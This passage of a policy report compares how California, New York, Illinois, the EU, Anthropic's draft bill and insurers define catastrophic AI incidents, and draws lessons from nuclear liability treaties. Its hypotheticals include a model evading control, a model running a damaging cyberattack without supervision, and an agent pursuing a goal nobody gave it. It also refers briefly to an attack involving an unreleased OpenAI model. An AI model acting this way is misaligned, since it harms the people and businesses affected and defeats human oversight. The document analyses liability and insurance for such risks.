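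The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes closer to a list of events. Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can sign it to help show that they comply with the act. A signatory must report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

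Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that uses California's figures, according to Politico's account, relayed in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would let the government have a model blocked only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on that scale. Because the draft is early and private (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026), the compute test listed for it in the table comes from the policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June.

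| Rule | Deaths or injuries | Damage | Causes | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Weapons help; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control | Above 10²⁶ |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Same | Same | Same |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Same as California | Same | Same | Same |
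| EU AI Act, systemic risk | No figure | No figure | High-impact capabilities of a general-purpose model | Presumed above 10²⁵ |
| EU code of practice, incident reports | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | Serious harm, with no minimum sum | Any incident to which the model contributed, directly or indirectly | Follows the act |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Biological weapon, cyberattack or evading control | Above 10²⁵, plus a test of revenue or research spending |

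Britain has no frontier AI statute to compare. China's rules on reporting cyber incidents, in force since November 2025, apply whether or not AI was involved. An incident falls in their most serious class if it causes direct losses above 100 million yuan, about $14 million. That is roughly a seventieth of California's figure, but the class determines how the victim reports the incident, not who pays for the losses.

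California's figures are a political choice more than a measurement. An earlier draft, which the California State Assembly analysed, required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The $1 billion figure is also only a fiftieth of the limit that Trout and colleagues suggest for private insurance, so an insurer that copied the California definition into an exclusion would refuse to cover some losses that the market could bear.

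Anthropic's draft bill shows how a definition can change when someone copies it. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft mirrors language in California's laws. But as reported, the draft requires the risk to be imminent, and it omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as crimes such as extortion. The consequences also differ, since California requires a developer to assess catastrophic risks and publish its findings, while the draft would let a federal judge halt the model.

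Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not regulate a model that might kill only a few people, and that AI-powered fraud would not count. The draft would still require tests, published reports and outside evaluations, so the first objection is overstated. But it is fair about the power to halt, which would not cover a model likely to kill 40 people.

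### An $800 million cyberattack in three countries

Suppose criminals use a frontier model to write malware that shuts down a logistics company and thousands of its customers. The attack causes $400 million of damage in the United States, $250 million in Germany and $150 million in Britain, and nobody dies.

The attack falls outside California's definition because its $800 million in damage is below the $1 billion threshold and because the criminals directed the model. The act covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful oversight. A court might also exclude some of the $800 million by deciding that lost sales are not damage to property. The earlier draft covered damage to "rights in money or property", which would have made lost income easier to include.

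The model might also be too small for California's definition to apply, however much damage it did. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the one the American states use.

In Europe, a developer that had signed the code would have to report the attack within five days of learning that its model was involved. The table shows how the answers change if the damage grows or the model acts alone, assuming the model's training compute exceeds every threshold.

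| Attack | California, New York and Illinois | EU code of practice | Anthropic's draft bill, if officials foresaw the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals direct the model; $800 million | Outside the definition | Report in five days | No power to halt |
| The model acts unsupervised; $800 million | Outside the definition | Report in five days | No power to halt |
| Criminals direct the model; $1.2 billion | Probably outside, because people supervised it | Report in five days | A judge could halt the model |
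| The model acts unsupervised; $1.2 billion | Inside the definition | Report in five days | A judge could halt the model |

The American states' definition concerns a risk, so even the $800 million attack might lead a developer to conclude that the next one could exceed $1 billion. The developer would then have to account for that risk in its safety framework. But an insurer deciding whether to pay a claim needs to know whether the attack that happened meets the definition.

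The state acts do not specify where the damage must occur. A court would probably add up the losses in all three countries. If a country copied the definition but counted only domestic damage, the total might never reach $1 billion. The threshold's value in other currencies also changes with exchange rates, since $1 billion is €909 million when a euro costs $1.10 and €833 million when it costs $1.20.

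Other parts of the definition depend on American institutions. It covers unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it, and each country defines those crimes in its own way. It also exempts lawful federal government activity. If an American cyber weapon escaped control and damaged French hospitals, California's definition might exempt it, but a French legislature would be very unlikely to copy that exemption.

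Legislators can also write a definition that misses the incident they had in mind. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

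### Rival definitions of artificial intelligence

Insurers' policies also rely on different official definitions of AI. Besides the form based on "human-defined objectives", Hunton quotes one that refers to "varying levels of autonomy" and to systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Hunton does not identify the forms or say where their wording comes from, but the wording of both forms matches official texts.

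The first phrase appears in the definition of an AI system that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. Congress put nearly the same words into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. In 2023 the OECD replaced "human-defined" objectives with "explicit or implicit objectives", but the American statute kept the old phrase. The second form matches the wording of Article 3 of the EU AI Act, which closely follows the OECD's revised definition. California and New York also use "explicit or implicit objectives", while Illinois takes its definition of AI from a state law on digital copies of people's voices and likenesses.

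| System | Form based on "human-defined objectives" | Form based on the EU definition |
|---|---|---|
| A fraud filter that follows rules a programmer wrote by hand | Probably AI, because it makes decisions towards a goal that people set | Probably not AI, because it only carries out rules that people wrote |
| A customer service chatbot | AI | AI |
| An agent that pursues a goal nobody gave it | Open to dispute | AI |

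This mismatch could leave a customer without cover. Suppose a bank's general policy excludes AI under the first definition, and the bank buys an AI policy that uses the second. When its fraud filter, which runs on hand-written rules, blocks thousands of genuine payments, the general insurer refuses the claim because the filter counts as AI under the first definition, and the AI insurer refuses it because the filter falls outside the second.

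Both insurers could refer to one official definition instead of writing their own. They would then have to specify the date of the version they are using, since an amendment in Brussels or Paris could otherwise change what a policy covered halfway through the year.

### Differences that a shared definition leaves in place

Even if every country defined catastrophic AI activity identically, the same accident would produce different claims. The EU's new product liability directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that seems likely.

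Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it does not cover purely financial losses or property used only for work. It would therefore do little for the German victims of the $800 million attack, which are businesses and would have to rely on contracts or on German rules about fault. American victims would also face an obstacle, because US courts often refuse negligence claims for financial loss alone. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, so rules on fault still differ among EU countries.

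Suppose a faulty AI update makes heating systems leak gas and injures 100 people in Munich and 100 in Manchester. The Munich victims could use the new directive, but those in Manchester would have to rely on a 1987 British statute that Parliament wrote with physical goods in mind and that may not cover software. The developer's insurer might therefore owe far more in Munich for the same injuries.

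The rules on insuring punitive damages vary even more. If an American jury awards $10 million in compensation and $40 million in punitive damages, the insurer could pay the full $50 million in a state that allows cover for punitive damages, but only $10 million in California. German courts do not award punitive damages, and in 1992 the country's highest civil court refused to enforce the punitive part of an American judgment. Some insurers try to avoid such limits with policies that apply whichever relevant law most favours cover, and insurers in Bermuda sell separate policies for American punitive damages. An exclusion for catastrophic AI events would need to specify whether it also applied to those policies.

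Countries also differ in who checks the policy wording. American insurers generally file their forms with each state, though part of the market is exempt. EU law forbids member states from requiring advance approval of ordinary commercial wording, but judges can reject it later. French law requires exclusions to be "formal and limited", and French courts refuse to apply an exclusion whose meaning needs interpretation. A clause that excluded losses "in any way involving" AI might satisfy an American regulator but not a French court. German courts can strike out unclear or unfair standard terms even in contracts between businesses.

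Some countries, including China, India and Brazil, generally forbid foreign insurers without a local licence from covering local risks. A multinational company therefore often buys a master policy at home and local policies elsewhere. A shared definition of uninsurable AI activity would have to appear in all these policies, in several languages.

A single American definition would also leave many of these differences in place. Anthropic recommends that any federal law preserve people's right to sue under state law. The House's FRONTIER Act would originally have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. A revision that one of its sponsors outlined in November would keep stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

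The trade group, which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most of those cannot concern catastrophic harm, since the definitions in California, New York and Illinois are nearly identical. The three states differ mainly in what they require developers to do. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York.

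### Model clauses and reinsurance contracts

Insurers could adopt a shared definition fastest through model clauses. Verisk's AI exclusions and Lloyd's cyberattack exclusions each took effect six or seven months after publication, and no legislature had to vote on them. Lloyd's can also impose a requirement on its own insurers, who cover businesses worldwide, whereas Verisk can only offer its forms to insurers.

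Courts in different legal systems interpret model clauses separately, so the same wording can have different effects. Most American courts read "arising out of" broadly, but a French court might reject a clause that contains it. Drafters could reduce the problem by relying on checkable facts, as the outline exclusion does, and by naming one country's law and one arbitration body for disputes. Choosing the law and the arbitration body in advance works for large companies that negotiate their policies, but the choice does not bind accident victims, who never signed the contract.

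A reinsurer can spread a definition through many countries by using it in the contracts it sells to insurers. Suppose an insurer sells 100 AI policies, each with a $50 million limit, and passes 80% of any loss to reinsurers. If one event led to full claims on every policy, the insurer would keep $1 billion of the loss. If its reinsurers excluded such events, it would keep all $5 billion, so it would probably add the same exclusion to its own policies or cut their limits. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, reinsurers' exclusions for terrorism led insurers in many countries to do this at once.

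Reinsurance contracts would also have to define a single event. For storms, many contracts count all losses within a fixed period, often 72 hours, as one event. A faulty model might harm customers for three weeks before anyone noticed, so a 72-hour rule could divide one fault into seven events. The outline exclusion would avoid this by counting each fault as one event. If the insurer and reinsurer disagreed, they would normally go to private arbitration, so other insurers would learn little from the outcome.

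Neither route has much force against a developer that pays its own losses, and a shared clause could still miss a secret laboratory.

Competition law limits how far insurers can coordinate. In 1988, American states began suing insurers, London reinsurers and the Insurance Services Office, which is now part of Verisk. They alleged that the defendants had threatened a boycott to force changes to the standard liability policy, including a wider pollution exclusion. American law exempts much of the insurance business from federal competition rules, but not boycotts. In 1993 the Supreme Court allowed the main claims to continue and held that American law could apply to what the reinsurers did in London.

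An optional clause that any insurer may use, change or ignore is much safer legally than an agreement to refuse cover. The EU takes a broadly similar view of standard terms, although its exemption for standard insurance conditions ended in 2010. A separate exemption for insurance pools ended in 2017, so companies that formed a pool for AI catastrophes would have to judge for themselves whether it was lawful. A statute requiring the pool would protect them better, at least in the country that passed it.

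### Technical standards

Standards bodies are better placed to harmonise the test for a dangerous ability than the threshold for harm. Engineers in different countries can run the same test on the same model and compare results, but their expertise gives them no basis for setting the threshold at $1 billion rather than $2 billion.

American state laws leave room for such a standard. California requires large developers to explain how they use international standards, but lets each company choose the capability thresholds it uses to check for catastrophic risk. From January 2027, a state department must recommend updates each year to the definition of a frontier model, taking international standards into account. The department's list of definitions to review does not include catastrophic risk, so that definition's figures of 50 people and $1 billion will stay the same unless legislators change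 them.

The code of practice is meant to serve until a formal European standard replaces it. If that standard and the companies' American frameworks used the same tests, an insurer could apply one capability threshold on both continents.

Developers already have to produce much of the evidence an insurer would need. Under the code, a signatory must generally update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, and must also update a report when a serious incident or near miss gives it reasonable grounds to doubt that the risks are acceptable. The second requirement is a working example of a near-miss trigger, though it only requires the developer to update a report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in a version that predates the bill's final passage, requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.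 The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, which might rule out a firm that the developer's own insurer owns.

Governments have been slower to accept one another's rules. California, New York and Illinois each let a developer meet some state duties by following an equivalent federal rule, once the state has designated one. None of them allows this for a European rule. A developer that reported an attack to the EU within five days might therefore have to report it again to California under a different definition.

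A standard can also be out of date before its committee finishes writing it. An insurance policy could leave the test questions to an independent evaluator, which would let countries keep the same definition.

### What the nuclear conventions achieved

Governments have used treaties to share a definition of an uninsurable danger. Western European countries signed the Paris Convention on nuclear liability in 1960, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 was open to the whole world. The Paris Convention defines a nuclear incident as any occurrence, or series of occurrences with the same origin, that causes nuclear damage. A 1997 revision of the Vienna Convention added events that create a grave and imminent threat of damage, but only so that people can recover the cost of preventing it.

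This definition sets no minimum for deaths or financial loss. It can be short because other articles list the installations and materials the treaty covers, so an operator knows before anything goes wrong that the rules apply. Each convention also lets an international body exempt installations or small amounts of material that pose little risk. An AI treaty could similarly let an international body change its technical thresholds without every parliament having to ratify them again.

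Both conventions make the operator of the installation liable without proof of fault and bar victims from suing its suppliers. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security. The revised Paris Convention requires at least €700 million, and the revised Vienna Convention about $400 million, part of which the state may provide. If the security falls short, the country where the installation stands must pay the difference, up to the liability limit. These sums are far smaller than the $90 billion of public damage at Fukushima, but the treaties guarantee that some money will be available.

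The courts of the country where the incident happened normally hear every claim. If nobody can establish where it happened, the claims go to the courts of the operator's home country. For the $800 million cyberattack, the second rule would probably send German and British victims to an American court, and their governments might well refuse to accept this. Hearing separate cases in all three countries instead would lose much of the benefit of a shared definition.

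Deciding who counts as the operator would be harder for AI. When one nuclear operator sends fuel to another, the treaties determine when responsibility passes between them. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download has no such operator to take over responsibility. Keeping the developer liable for every later use would make open release very hard to insure, but making each user liable would leave victims with claims against people who cannot pay.

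Countries remained split between the two treaties. The Paris Convention has 16 parties, nearly all in Western Europe, while the Vienna Convention has about 40, many of them in Eastern Europe and Latin America. The Soviet Union belonged to neither when Chernobyl exploded in 1986, so foreign victims had no claim under either treaty. In 1988 governments agreed a protocol that lets victims in the countries of one treaty claim under the other, but it applies only between countries that have ratified it. Governments signed a revision of the Paris Convention in 2004, but it took effect only in 2022.

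The United States, China and Japan did not join either convention. American law lets victims sue a reactor's supplier, which the two conventions do not allow, although the operator's cover pays the damages. The United States and Japan later joined a third treaty, which makes an exception for the American arrangement. Countries could therefore agree on what a nuclear incident was and still disagree for decades about who should be liable for it.

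An AI treaty would achieve little without the United States and China, where most frontier developers work. For the United States to join, two-thirds of the Senate would have to support the treaty. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of even ordinary federal AI laws as uncertain under divided government.

### Developers that move to the laxest country

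A developer could avoid a duty to insure by training its models somewhere without one. If $50 billion of cover cost $5 billion a year, a move that cost less than $25 billion would pay for itself within five years. Long contracts for data centres would delay such a move, but they would have less effect on where the developer built its next data centre.

Shipping rules show one way to reduce the incentive. An oil pollution treaty with well over 100 members requires any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil to show proof of insurance to enter a member's port, whatever flag it flies. Owners who register a ship in a lax country must still follow the rule to use those ports. The EU AI Act similarly applies to any developer that sells models in the EU, wherever it is based.

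A country's power to make AI developers buy insurance would depend on how much its market is worth to them. A developer that made a profit of $20 billion a year in the EU would rather pay a $5 billion premium than leave. It would probably leave a country where it made $200 million, unless that country joined a larger group of countries with the same requirement. A shared definition would make such a group easier to form, because a developer might need several policies for the same model if each member used its own definition.

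Governments can't use market access to regulate a model that its developer never sells. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was training several models that it never meant to release. California requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, but a company could do its most dangerous research abroad and sell only finished models at home.

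Governments could close part of this gap by letting a developer sell in their market only if it proves that all its frontier training is insured, wherever it takes place. They would need the right to inspect foreign laboratories, or at least to see an independent auditor's report on them. Export controls could also help, since a developer cannot train a frontier model in a country that lacks the chips. Crowell & Moring expects Congress may restrict exports of AI chips before the new members take their seats.
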